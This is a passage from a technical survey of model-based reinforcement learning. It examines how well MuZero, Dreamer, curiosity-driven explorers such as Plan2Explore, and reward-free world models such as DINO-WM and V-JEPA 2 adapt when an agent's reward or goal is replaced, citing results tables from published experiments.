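These results may understate what the search could do after a swap. The policy networks in these tests already suited the goal, so the search had little to correct. With a new goal, the policy would be wrong and the search would have more to correct. In their own three environments, He et al. also found larger benefits from planning than Hamrick et al. did.

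Another test by Hamrick and colleagues is less encouraging. When they replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which examines all actions in order and ignores the policy prior, performance collapsed. It also collapsed when this search used the true simulator, so errors in the learned dynamics couldn't be the cause. In Sokoban, choosing whichever of the five available actions had the highest predicted value was much worse than following the policy network.

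Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function is often wrong about actions that the policy rarely takes. The agent seldom sees the results of those actions during training, and the prior normally keeps the search away from them. This can happen even when the goal hasn't changed. The result suggests that keeping the values and discarding only the prior would work badly, even if the new goal is close to the old one.

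They also tested whether search helps when the environment changes, by training agents on up to 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then testing them on new mazes. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and then reduced performance. With the true simulator, search helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on the new mazes. The reward stayed the same, so the experiment tested new layouts, not new goals. But it shows that even a perfect model can't compensate for poor value estimates and a poor policy at the search budgets they tried.

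### What the latent states contain

Retraining the value and policy networks would solve many of these problems, provided that the latent states contain the information the new goal depends on. The theory allows MuZero to leave out anything that doesn't affect the old values, but it doesn't predict how much a trained network leaves out.

A decoder trained to turn MuZero's latent states back into images can show what information those states keep. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained one for Chaser and Climber, two Procgen games with automatically generated levels. They kept the decoder from influencing the latent states, so its images showed what an ordinary MuZero had kept.

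In Chaser, MuZero's latent state for the current moment encoded the precise position of the player's character, but the latent state after five predicted steps no longer did. In a second version of MuZero, also trained to reconstruct images, the predicted states still tracked the character.

This suggests that MuZero can lose even details it needs for its own goal. On unseen levels of Climber, adding reconstruction raised the normalised score from 0.42 to 0.76. In Chaser, the score stayed at 0.24 despite the clearer images, but a contrastive loss raised it to 0.89. So clearer images don't guarantee better planning, and the best way to make a model more complete may depend on the environment.

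Guei and colleagues decoded latent states in five games, but they trained the decoder together with the rest of MuZero. This encouraged their models to keep visual detail, which ordinary MuZero training does not do, so the results are something of a best case. The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were accurate and stayed recognisable over several predicted steps. The decoded Atari images were worse, especially beyond the five steps used in training, and small moving objects often blurred or disappeared.

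In Breakout, the decoder couldn't draw the ball, but the agent scored about 359 points, which it probably couldn't have done without tracking the ball. An object's absence from a decoded image is therefore weak evidence that the latent state doesn't contain it, because the decoder may have failed to draw something so small.

Guei and colleagues tested the final model on positions from games played at the start of training, when the agent still played badly. The model decoded these positions less accurately than recent ones, and its errors were generally larger. This is the clearest warning for a reward swap, because an agent with a new reward may spend much of its time in positions that the old policy had learned to avoid.

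They also explain that MuZero can play so well with an inaccurate model because its search averages the values of many positions. In Go, the errors partly cancelled out because some values were too high and others too low. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, this wasn't enough, and performance fell when the search grew to thousands of simulations. After a reward swap, averaging wouldn't remove the old goal from the values, because those errors consistently favour the states that the old goal favoured.

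Adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero didn't reduce performance much in the five games above. However, *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero* (Popovici, 2025) found that it failed to improve scores in three Atari games when the agent had only about 100,000 steps of experience. A loss that keeps predicted latent states close to real ones helped in some of those games. The results for both losses depended heavily on their weights in training.

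### New tasks for a robot arm

Anand and colleagues also tested MuZero on new goals in Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up or pushing an object. The agent trains on 10 tasks in the ML-10 benchmark and 45 in ML-45, then faces tasks it has never seen.

The agents learned from camera images for 50 million frames. The experimenters then tested them on the new tasks without further training ("zero-shot") and again after fine-tuning for 10 million steps on those tasks. For comparison, they built a Q-learning agent that was as similar to MuZero as possible but learned action values without planning.

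| Benchmark | Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, zero-shot | New tasks, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| | MuZero with reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| ML-45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| | MuZero with reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |
| | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |

MuZero did well on the training tasks but usually failed at new ones until it had trained on them. Training on more tasks didn't clearly help, but the two benchmarks have different test tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. The figures also come from only three runs per agent, and two for each version of MuZero on ML-10.

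We can't conclude much about the model from the success after fine-tuning. Q-learning, which doesn't plan with a model, ended up slightly ahead of the ordinary MuZero on ML-45. Pre-trained agents learned the new tasks faster than agents trained from scratch, which Anand and colleagues call weak positive transfer, but this benefit could have come from the visual features or general skill at moving the arm.

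Anand and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor transfer:

- The training data came from pursuing the old tasks, so the model may be inaccurate in the situations that matter for new ones.
- The model learned from task-specific signals and may have concentrated on features that mattered for the old tasks.
- The agent had to discover the new reward by exploring, and this could be the main difficulty even if the model is good.
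- The agent saw only the last 15 frames, which may be too little to work out what the task is.

If missing features were the main problem, as the second explanation holds, the reconstruction variant should have done better on the new tasks, because it learns to reproduce the whole image. Its zero-shot success hardly changed, falling by 1.5 points on ML-10 and rising by 0.8 on ML-45. The variant finished higher after fine-tuning, but showed no benefit when success was measured over the whole period.

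This isn't strong evidence that the features were good enough, though, because the agent never had access to the new reward. Its reward output, values and policy prior all came from the old tasks, so even with perfect features it would have searched for the wrong goal.

The agent's one source of information about the new task was its past rewards, which Anand and colleagues included in its input because this made the task easier to infer during training. The agent could in principle use these rewards to infer which movements were rewarded and adjust its behavior. The zero-shot test therefore measured how well the agent could infer an unfamiliar goal from a short history, which is a useful ability but different from taking on a goal that the owner supplies.

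A clean swap would have given MuZero the correct reward function for each new task and let it plan or retrain with it. Success would then suggest that the third or fourth explanation was right, while continued failure would point to the data or the model. The published numbers can't be used to distinguish these cases. They show that the complete agent doesn't adapt by itself, but not that a MuZero model is useless for new rewards.

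### Retraining on old games

MuZero already has most of what a more thorough reward swap needs. A version called MuZero Reanalyze reruns the search on stored games with the latest networks, which produces better training targets without new experience. Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced it to reduce the amount of data needed for training. With 200 million frames of Atari play per game, it reached a median score of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent given the same amount of data.

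An owner could adapt it to a new goal as follows:

1. Compute the new reward for every stored step.
2. Run the search again on the stored positions, with the new reward in place of the old.
3. Train all three functions on the new rewards, values and visit counts, and repeat.

This is roughly MuZero's equivalent of retraining Dreamer's actor in imagination. The representation may also recover features that the old goal didn't need, since the original observations are still in memory. But the model's latent states were trained only to predict the old quantities, so its representation and dynamics can't stay frozen and have to change too.

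The old values would take some time to disappear. In the Atari setup of Guei and colleagues, for example, the value target consists of five real rewards followed by the search's value estimate. The discount factor is 0.997, so the estimate has a weight of 0.997⁵, or about 0.985. If the new reward is rare, most of the first targets would consist almost entirely of values for the old goal. Resetting the value and policy outputs before the first search would avoid this, but the search would then have no guidance until the new reward had spread back through the stored positions.

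Relabelling also doesn't improve coverage. If MuZero has mastered chess, its replay buffer contains mostly well-played games, which provide few useful examples for a new goal of losing as quickly as possible. The agent would have to play new games, or have explored more widely before it was given a goal, as a curiosity-trained version of MuZero did.

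## Exploring without reward: Plan2Explore and a curiosity-trained MuZero

An owner can relabel everything an agent has seen, but relabelling can't supply experience the agent never had. One remedy is to let the agent explore before anyone gives it a goal, so that its data doesn't depend on an earlier goal. The agent still needs a reason to prefer one action over another, and the usual choice is curiosity, a reward for reaching situations its networks can't yet predict well. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward because it comes from the agent's own networks instead of a task.

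*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent of this kind built on Dreamer.

### Disagreement as a reward

Plan2Explore adds five small networks to Dreamer, each of which predicts one step ahead. A predictor takes the current latent state and an action, and outputs a guess at the embedding of the next image, a vector of 1,024 numbers that the encoder computes from it. The predictors start from different random weights and see the stored data in a different order. Where there is plenty of data, their predictions converge. Elsewhere they extrapolate differently, and the exploration reward measures by how much:

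D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σ (μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))², summed over k = 1, …, K.

Here K is 5, μₖ is the prediction of network k, and μ̄ is the average of the five predictions. Exploration then repeats three steps:

1. Train the world model and the five predictors on the stored data, which begins with a few random episodes.
2. Train an exploration actor and critic in imagination, with D as the reward.
3. Run this actor in the real environment and store what happens.

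Because the actor trains in imagination, it can learn to head for places where the predictors will disagree several steps from now. For example, a robot in the kitchen can set off for a bedroom it has barely seen. Sekar and colleagues compared this with a version that could look only one step beyond its stored experience. On the cheetah's running task, data from the one-step version led to a return of 9 out of 1,000, while data from the full version led to 784.

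### Why noise should stop being interesting

A simpler kind of curiosity rewards the agent for its prediction errors. This fails if the agent finds a television showing static, because it can never predict the next image. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 however long the agent watches.

Disagreement, by contrast, shrinks with training even when the outcome is random. Early on, the five predictors might output 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.05. With enough data they all approach 0.5, the average outcome, and the variance approaches 0. The static is still unpredictable, but the predictors' outputs barely differ, so the agent has no reason to stay.

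Sekar and colleagues relate this to expected information gain, which is how much the next observation h would tell the agent about the right parameters w for its model:

I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a).

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about h. The second is the noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the right parameters. Plan2Explore gives every predictor the same fixed noise level, so the second term is constant, and maximising information gain means maximising the first. That term has no convenient formula, so Plan2Explore uses the variance of the predictions instead.

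All this holds in the limit of a lot of data and networks that fit it well. In practice the encoder is also still training, so the predictors' target embeddings keep changing. The simulated bodies in the experiments move almost deterministically, so the experiments barely test how quickly the agent stops seeking out real noise.

### From exploration to a task

Once exploration ends, someone supplies a reward function. The agent uses it to relabel its memory, then fits a reward predictor and trains a new actor and critic in imagination, as described for Dreamer. It can then practise the task by running the new actor, storing the episodes with their rewards, and repeating the process.

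When the agent skips this practice, the paper calls the result "zero-shot" because the agent gets no new experience. The agent still trains new networks for each task, so this case belongs in the third row of the earlier ladder of swaps.

Relabelling is easy in a simulator because the rewards in these experiments depend on quantities, such as the cheetah's speed, that the simulator provides exactly. The owner of a robot that stored only camera images would need another way to work out its speed in each image.

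### Results on 20 control tasks

The main test covered 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten different bodies, camera images of 64 × 64 pixels, and three random seeds per experiment. Plan2Explore explored for 3.5 million steps without reward. The comparison agents were Dreamer, which received the task's reward for all 3.5 million steps, and Dreamer-based agents that explored by prediction error or by random actions. A selection of the returns shows how uneven the results were:

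| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | Random actions | Dreamer with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper, hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Pendulum, swing up | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Two-legged walker, walk | 911 | 889 | 766 | 966 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Reacher, hard | 67 | 124 | 4 | 438 |
| Quadruped, walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
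| Average of all 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

According to the abstract, Plan2Explore almost matches an agent with access to rewards. On average it reached 81% of Dreamer's return, which is impressive for data collected without any knowledge of the task. But it did worse than random actions on four tasks, including all three finger tasks, and worse than curiosity based on prediction error on eight.

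A little training with the reward closed much of the gap. On eight of the tasks, the agents explored for 1 million steps without the reward, then trained for 150,000 steps with it. Plan2Explore averaged 644, compared with 700 for a Dreamer agent that had the reward for all 1.15 million steps.

Relabelling worked here on most tasks, with an older Dreamer and no labels for positions, whereas DreamerV3 had relabelling failures in the maze experiments. The control tasks differ from the mazes in several ways, though, and many give some reward for partial success, which makes a reward predictor much easier to fit.

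### A model trained for one task and used for another

The 20-task comparison scores Dreamer only on the task it trained for. For a reward swap, the more useful comparison gives both agents a task that neither has trained for. Sekar and colleagues ran one with the cheetah, using four rewards in the same environment:

| Task | Reward at each step, between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Run forward | Forward speed, up to 10 metres per second |
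| Run backward | Backward speed, up to 10 metres per second |
| Flip forward | Forward rotation, up to 5 radians per second |
| Flip backward | Backward rotation, up to 5 radians per second |

Dreamer collected all its data while learning to run forward, while Plan2Explore collected its data without reward. The researchers then tested both agents on all four tasks without any new experience.

Dreamer ran forward well but failed at the other three tasks, including running backward. On those three, it did about as well as an agent whose data came from random actions. Plan2Explore did well on all four and beat Dreamer on the three new ones. The paper plots these returns without listing them, but its 20-task comparison gives an idea of how far Plan2Explore trails Dreamer on the original task, where Plan2Explore scored 784 and Dreamer 889.

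This is the most direct evidence so far that pursuing one goal can leave a Dreamer model unfit for another. The cheetah's body and physics were the same throughout, and a camera image of the cheetah shows everything needed for running backward.

The most likely cause is the data. A cheetah that has learned to run forward spends nearly all its time doing so, so its model has to extrapolate to predict what happens at high speed in the other direction. The reward also helped to train Dreamer's latent state, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect on the representation. But DreamerV3 later turned out to depend mainly on reconstruction for its latent state, so it seems unlikely that the reward had removed information about backward movement from Dreamer's. A cleaner test would train a new model on Dreamer's stored images without any reward. If that model also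 failed, the data would be the cause.

That experiment used only one body, the cheetah, and the new tasks were about as far from the old one as that body allows. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, tested a smaller change of task with the two-legged walker and more recent agents. They trained an agent to stand, then used its model to train policies for standing, walking and running. They did the same with models from 24 kinds of intrinsic reward, each after 1 million steps.

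They measured the benefit of exploring as

The score is the return with the exploring agent's model minus the return with the standing agent's model, expressed as a percentage of the return of an agent trained on the task itself.

The last of these returns was about 944 for walking and 553 for running. The gains appear only in plots. Curiosity methods transferred best overall. With camera images, methods that reward an agent for learning distinguishable skills did much worse than curiosity methods or methods that seek out rarely visited states. Transfer therefore depends heavily on which intrinsic reward drives the exploration.

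### Random network distillation in MuZero

Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, tried a similar remedy on MuZero. They used the version that Anand and colleagues had found to transfer well, which has an additional loss: each predicted latent state should match one computed from the image that actually followed. For the intrinsic reward, they chose random network distillation, which works like this:

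1. Create a target network with random weights and never train it. It turns each image o into a vector z.
2. Train a second network to predict z from o, using the images that the agent has seen.
3. Use the squared error, (z − ẑ)², as the reward, where ẑ is the prediction.

The vector z has no particular meaning, so the second network can only learn it from examples. Its error should therefore be low for familiar images and high for new ones. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), which introduced the method, checked this on images of digits. The more examples of a digit the second network had trained on, the smaller its error on unseen images of that digit. The paper also raises the objection that a powerful enough training algorithm might copy the target network perfectly, which would make the error low for new images too.

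The method detects unfamiliar images, while Plan2Explore uses disagreement to find actions with uncertain results. A robot may have seen every corner of the laundry room without ever pressing the buttons on the washing machine, and only disagreement would directly favour pressing them.

Walker and colleagues replaced the reward in MuZero's loss with this error, so the search, value function and policy prior all optimized for novelty. After exploration, the agent trained on a real task with only the task's reward. It didn't relabel its old experience and had to discover the reward by acting, which puts this method in the last and most demanding row of the ladder.

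### Crafter, RoboDesk and Meta-World

Crafter is a simple two-dimensional relative of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. Many of them require others first. The agents explored for 150 million steps and then trained with the reward for 1 million. The researchers also built an agent that learned action values without a model, and used it for the first phase, the second or both:

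| Exploration | Training with reward | Score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a model | With a model | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| With a model | Without a model | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Without a model | With a model | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Without a model | Without a model | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | With a model | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| None | DreamerV3, for comparison | 14.5 | 11.7 |

The increase from 4.4 to 16.4 looks enormous, but it partly reflects how the score works. If sᵢ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, the score over N achievements is

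S = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1.

Raising a rare achievement from 0% to 10% adds 2.4 to the sum, while raising a common one from 50% to 100% adds only 0.7. The percentages also cover the whole second phase, so an agent that starts well gets credit for it. Exploring raised the final reward from 8.5 to 12.7.

DreamerV3 scored 14.5 with no exploration phase and only 1 million steps in total. That is hard to distinguish from the 16.4 MuZero scored after exploring, because the margin of error is about 1.5 for both agents. Exploration therefore helped MuZero a lot, but mostly by bringing it up to DreamerV3's level.

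RoboDesk simulates a robot arm at a desk. The objects were the same in both phases, so only the reward changed. On nine tasks, the agent that had explored learned faster than one trained from scratch, but its final performance was no higher. The speedup was clearest on tasks with several steps or difficult handling, such as lifting a ball, and small for pushing a button or opening a drawer.

In Meta-World, the arm stayed the same but the test tasks involved new objects. Exploration gave a small advantage for roughly the first 20 million frames and none after that. Walker and colleagues suspect that only knowledge of how the arm moves carried over, and that this wasn't enough. This experiment tests a change of environment, so it offers little evidence about reward swaps, except that what an agent learns about one set of objects may be of little use for another.

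### Which parts carried the transfer

To find out what exploration had contributed in Crafter, the researchers first transferred the whole agent trained by exploration. They then removed parts of it in turn, starting those parts from random weights instead.

Resetting the outputs attached to the dynamics model reduced performance slightly. Also resetting the dynamics model, and then the policy prior, reduced it further each time. Resetting the value and reward outputs for the current state made no visible difference. The dynamics model and the policy prior had therefore both carried useful knowledge into the new task.

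This is surprising after the previous section, where an old policy prior could keep the search from ever trying the right action. The result differs here because a prior trained on novelty has had to learn many ways of reaching new situations, and in Crafter those overlap heavily with the achievements. For example, an agent has to make a stone pickaxe before it can see what one does.

Walker and colleagues suggest that methods that transfer only the model, like Plan2Explore, could benefit from transferring the policy too. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they never transferred the dynamics model without the policy prior. We therefore don't know how much the dynamics model would have helped by itself.

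### When a curious policy gets in the way

The unsupervised reinforcement learning benchmark gives an agent 2 million frames without reward and then 100,000 frames to learn a task. It has twelve tasks, four each for a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a robot arm called Jaco. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, worked through it with DreamerV2 and several kinds of curiosity, in more than 2,000 experiments. Their scores are percentages of what Dreamer achieves with 2 million frames of reward on each task:

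| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2 without exploration | 28.2% |
| Plan2Explore | 76.6% |
| Plan2Explore, reusing only the helpful networks | 83.1% |
| The same, with search added when acting | 88.9% |
| The same, with a different curiosity reward | 93.6% |

The reward in the last row is the divergence between the latent state estimated with the new image and the one predicted without it. PlaNet is trained to reduce this same divergence.

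"Reusing only the helpful networks" meant always keeping the world model, always discarding the critic, and keeping the actor only for some tasks. A critic trained on curiosity was consistently harmful because it predicts novelty instead of task reward. The actor helped the quadruped a lot and the walker a little, in tasks that reward almost every movement in the right direction. It hurt the Jaco arm, which gets a reward only near a target. The exploring actor tended to move the arm far from its starting position, while the targets were usually closer. The harm grew when the researchers shrank the rewarded area.

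That qualifies the result from Crafter. A curious policy is still trained for a particular goal, and it helps when the new reward happens to be found in states the policy was already trained to reach.

The added search samples action sequences from both the actor and a distribution that it refines as PlaNet does. It uses the critic to estimate rewards beyond the search's five-step horizon. Adding the search raised average performance for all three bodies.

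Rajeswar and colleagues also tried something close to a pure swap. They fitted a reward predictor to the exploration data and searched with the frozen model, without a policy, a critic or any new experience. This did better than an agent with no exploration, but it was generally weak, and 100,000 frames of practice improved it considerably. The frozen model tended to do worse, relative to the practised one, on tasks where practice had changed the dynamics model more (a correlation of −0.62). So 2 million frames of curiosity-driven exploration had left gaps in the dynamics model that a better reward predictor wouldn't have filled.

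A better-structured model can fill some of these gaps. In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022), agents explored a playground guided by model disagreement. A planner then received the reward function for a new task, which was to move every object to one place. After 100 rounds of free play and no further training, it succeeded 70% of the time with a model built around separate objects and 8% of the time with an ordinary network. The ordinary network gained less from curious exploration because it generalised poorly from one object to the next.

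### What 24 kinds of curiosity achieved

The study by Keller and colleagues is the broadest recent comparison, and its design suits the question of swapping rewards. During exploration, task rewards could train a separate reward predictor but not the world model. To test adaptation, the researchers replaced the actor, critic and reward predictor with new ones, so any benefit had to come from the world model and the stored data.

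On 25 control tasks that used joint readings instead of images, several methods matched an agent trained on the task without practicing it themselves. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best method reached 51%. The researchers blame the gap on the long chains of achievements, where the agent has to find one resource before it can learn what the next one does. Images alone don't explain the gap, because the walker's results held up with images too.

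After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the best agent reached a return of 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. An agent without exploration needed about 3.1 million steps to match the best agent. The best agent's reward multiplied novelty within the episode by novelty over the agent's whole life, which was measured by random network distillation.

That comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. For a single goal, exploring first takes 5.5 million steps in total, compared with 3.1 million without exploration. If a second goal benefited equally, the totals would be 6.0 million with exploration and 6.2 million without. Exploration therefore makes sense for an owner who expects to change the goal, or whose robot can explore when idle.

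Simple methods performed well. Averaged over nine combinations of environment and model, disagreement raised returns after practice by 19.8% of a task-trained agent's return, and prediction error raised them by 17.7%. Two measures of disagreement that were more elaborate than the original did worse, with gains of 18.0% and 10.7%.

In Craftax, training the new policy for longer in the frozen model improved its first attempts up to 50,000 updates, but made it learn less from real practice afterwards. By 500,000 updates, the first attempts were no longer improving. The researchers think the policy becomes committed to what the model has learned, which is a problem if its training data didn't include the later achievements.

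### Curiosity is also a goal

An agent that explores without a task reward still maximises a reward, and that reward determines what data it collects. Plan2Explore rewards actions whose results, as represented by its encoder, are hard to predict. Those results may have little to do with the owner's future goals.

In the laundry basket example, a swinging door might change 500 of the 1,024 numbers in the embedding, and a sock in the basket 5. If the predictors disagree equally about each number, the door earns the agent 100 times as much reward as the sock. If the encoder leaves out the sock altogether, the predictors can't disagree about it, and the agent will never look in the basket out of curiosity. The predictors can also agree about a rare event because none of them has seen it. If the washing machine floods once in 10,000 runs, they may all confidently predict a dry floor, so their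 agreement doesn't always mean that the agent has learned what can happen.

Several experimental results suggest this. Plan2Explore's return on the reacher task fell from 531 to 67 when the target was smaller, while Dreamer's fell from 544 to 438. Hitting a small target also requires more precision, so size in the image is only part of the explanation. In a simulated kitchen, Keller and colleagues found that random network distillation led to success on the microwave task every time. None of the 24 methods led to success on the hinged cabinet, and only one did on the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts.

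Rajeswar and colleagues tested more directly whether curiosity rewards the behaviour that tasks need. They had an expert agent perform each task and measured how much intrinsic reward its behaviour would have earned. Ideally, this reward would be highest for the tasks that the exploring agent was still bad at. That was largely true of the divergence-based reward, which had a correlation of −0.60 with performance. The correlation was −0.34 for Plan2Explore, which could easily be chance with so few tasks, and about zero for random network distillation.

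Exploration also needs varied environments. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), agents explored many versions of an environment with Plan2Explore. On unfamiliar versions of a block-sorting task, they later scored 0.29 if the training versions had been chosen at random, and 0.50 if selection had favoured versions where the world model still made large errors. *InDRiVE* (2025) used disagreement to pretrain a driving agent in simulation and reports that the agent then learned to avoid collisions in unfamiliar towns with little practice. On real roads, a car that looks for situations it can't predict would be a serious hazard.

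The theory of reward-free exploration offers a guarantee for every possible reward, but only with finitely many distinguishable states and far more data than one goal requires. Practical methods have to favour some discoveries over others. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) designed *SENSEI* to favour what people find interesting, arguing that general forms of curiosity often lead an agent to discover only low-level interactions. In their RoboDesk experiments, Plan2Explore mostly stretched the robot's arm, which occasionally closed a cabinet or knocked a block off the table but taught the agent little about drawers.

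SENSEI takes pairs of images from a Plan2Explore run and has GPT-4 pick the more interesting image in each pair. A network learns to reproduce these preferences as a reward, and the world model learns to predict that reward. The agent seeks out interesting states, and once it reaches one, it gives more weight to disagreement so that it tries new things there. It handled most objects on the desk more often than Plan2Explore did. In two dungeon puzzles involving keys, a new policy learned the task faster with SENSEI's world model than with Plan2Explore's, which wasn't consistently better than starting DreamerV3 from scratch.

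Both parts of the reward were necessary. Without the disagreement part, the agent in one puzzle carried the key to the chest and then stayed beside it, because standing there already counted as interesting and opening the chest would have ended the episode.

This kind of guidance deliberately makes the data less neutral between goals. It should help with goals that resemble what people usually do at a desk, and GPT-4 probably judges those well. The arm stretches might be more useful to an owner who wants the robot to dust the back of the cabinet.

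## World models trained on data without rewards

An agent doesn't have to explore if someone has already recorded suitable data. A world model can learn from images and actions alone, and the owner can wait to give the agent a goal until it has to act. Such a model has no reward predictor, value function or policy left over from an old task. Dreamer 4 also started with recorded video, but it then learned rewards and a policy for a fixed list of tasks.

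*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings to avoid the narrow data that an agent collects while pursuing one goal, but the recordings still have to cover enough of the environment.

### Using a picture as the goal

DINO-WM's encoder is DINOv2, an existing network trained on a large collection of images. It divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The encoder stays frozen while a second network learns to predict the next patch descriptions from recent ones and the agent's actions. The owner specifies the goal with a picture of the desired result, and planning works like this:

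1. Encode the current image as z₀ and the goal image as z_g.
2. Draw a set of action sequences and roll each one forward from z₀ to a predicted final state ẑ.
3. Give each sequence the cost ‖ẑ − z_g‖², the squared distance between its predicted result and the goal.
4. Refit the distribution to the cheapest sequences and repeat, as PlaNet does with the highest rewards.
5. Perform the first few actions, take a new image and start again.

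A new goal changes only z_g, so it requires no training. Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with the world models of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. All three learned from the same recordings without rewards, and all three planned by search. Each entry is the success rate over 50 pairs of starting points and goals:

| Task | Recorded trajectories | DINO-WM | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball through a maze | 2,000 | 98% | 100% | 0% |
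| Pass through a door in a wall | 1,920 | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| Match the pose of a two-jointed arm | 3,000 | 92% | 64% | 0% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 18,500 | 90% | 30% | 0% |

TD-MPC2 normally relies on rewards to learn its latent states, and without them it learned nothing useful. DreamerV3 can still learn by reconstructing images, and its model was good enough for search in the two simplest tasks. This is more evidence that Dreamer's world model doesn't depend much on reward.

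The block-pushing data came from replaying expert trajectories with added noise, so whoever produced those trajectories was already pursuing a similar goal. In a separate test, the success rate at pushing the block rose sharply with the amount of data, from 8% with 200 trajectories to 48% with 1,000 and 92% with all 18,500.

The choice of encoder also made a large difference. Zhou and colleagues changed only the pretrained encoder and tested the planner again. In the maze, it succeeded at least 94% of the time with every encoder. In the door task, success fell from 96% to 58% when DINOv2 summarised the whole image in one vector, and to 12% with a standard image classifier. None of these encoders had learned from a task reward in these environments, but they weren't equally useful for every goal. A single vector can probably identify a room but lose the exact position of its door.

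### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to real robot arms. They first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned by predicting hidden parts of a video in its own latent space instead of reproducing the pixels. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a remotely operated arm. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no labels for task, reward or success.

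The planner again searches for actions whose predicted result is close to an encoded goal image. Assran and colleagues tested it in two labs that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy that learns by imitation, which they had fine-tuned on recordings from the same dataset. Each figure covers 20 trials:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
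| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar lab, but people did part of the planning. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied three pictures of the object, in the gripper, near its destination, and then in place. The planner used each picture as its goal for a fixed number of steps. It planned only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper at most about 13 cm. Without the intermediate pictures, it would have needed to plan much further ahead, which Assran and colleagues list as a limitation.

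The cap on movement also kept the planner's actions close to those in the training data, since larger actions were unusual in the recordings. The model was still sensitive to the camera's position because it has to infer from the image which way an action will move the arm, often without seeing the robot's base. The researchers tried several camera positions before they found one that worked well. Planning each action took 16 seconds, compared with 4 minutes using Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning with Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task.

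### Planning or a trained policy?

Recordings without rewards can also train a policy directly. A goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as input, can learn by treating states reached later in a recorded trajectory as that trajectory's goals. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five model-free methods with a planner that searches in a learned latent space in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They used 23 datasets from simple navigation tasks, which let them control exactly what the data contained.

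Their main environment had two rooms joined by a door, and the goal was always in the other room:

| Method | Success with good data | Success when no recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with a world model | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| Four goal-conditioned policies | 86.0% to 96.4% | 8.4% to 26.3% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |

With plenty of good data, the planner came last. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gains less from skilful trajectories because it learns only the dynamics and doesn't copy behaviour. It held up better than the goal-conditioned policies when the recordings were short or consisted of random movements. It also needed the least data, succeeding almost half the time when trained on only a few thousand recorded steps.

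HILP did best at joining separate pieces of experience. It learns a latent space where the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any chosen direction in that space. DINO-WM's distance doesn't reflect the number of steps, because two positions on opposite sides of a wall can look almost the same even if the way round is long.

Sobal and colleagues also tried a real reward swap. They replaced the goal with a second agent that chased the first by the shortest path and had to be avoided. Only the sign of the cost had to change for the planner to look for actions leading far from the chaser. Without further training, the planner avoided capture more successfully than HILP. The comparison excluded the goal-conditioned policies because they can only approach a goal.

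This is clear evidence that the same dynamics model can be used to plan for opposite goals, though both goals depend on the same information, namely the agent's position and the position of one other point. A goal that depended on something else, such as the colour of the floor, would have been a harder test of the latent state.

The planner also did best in unfamiliar mazes after training on only five layouts. But it was slower, taking 13.4 seconds per episode compared with about 0.1 seconds for an ordinary policy.

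### What a picture can't specify

A reward function can give every state a different value, but a goal image picks out only one state. An image can't express "any clean shirt will do" or "finish as quickly as you can". DINO-WM's cost function depends only on the final predicted state, so it also can't penalize the robot for breaking things on the way. The dynamics model could support such goals, but the owner would have to write a cost function in terms of patch descriptions that nobody knows how to read.

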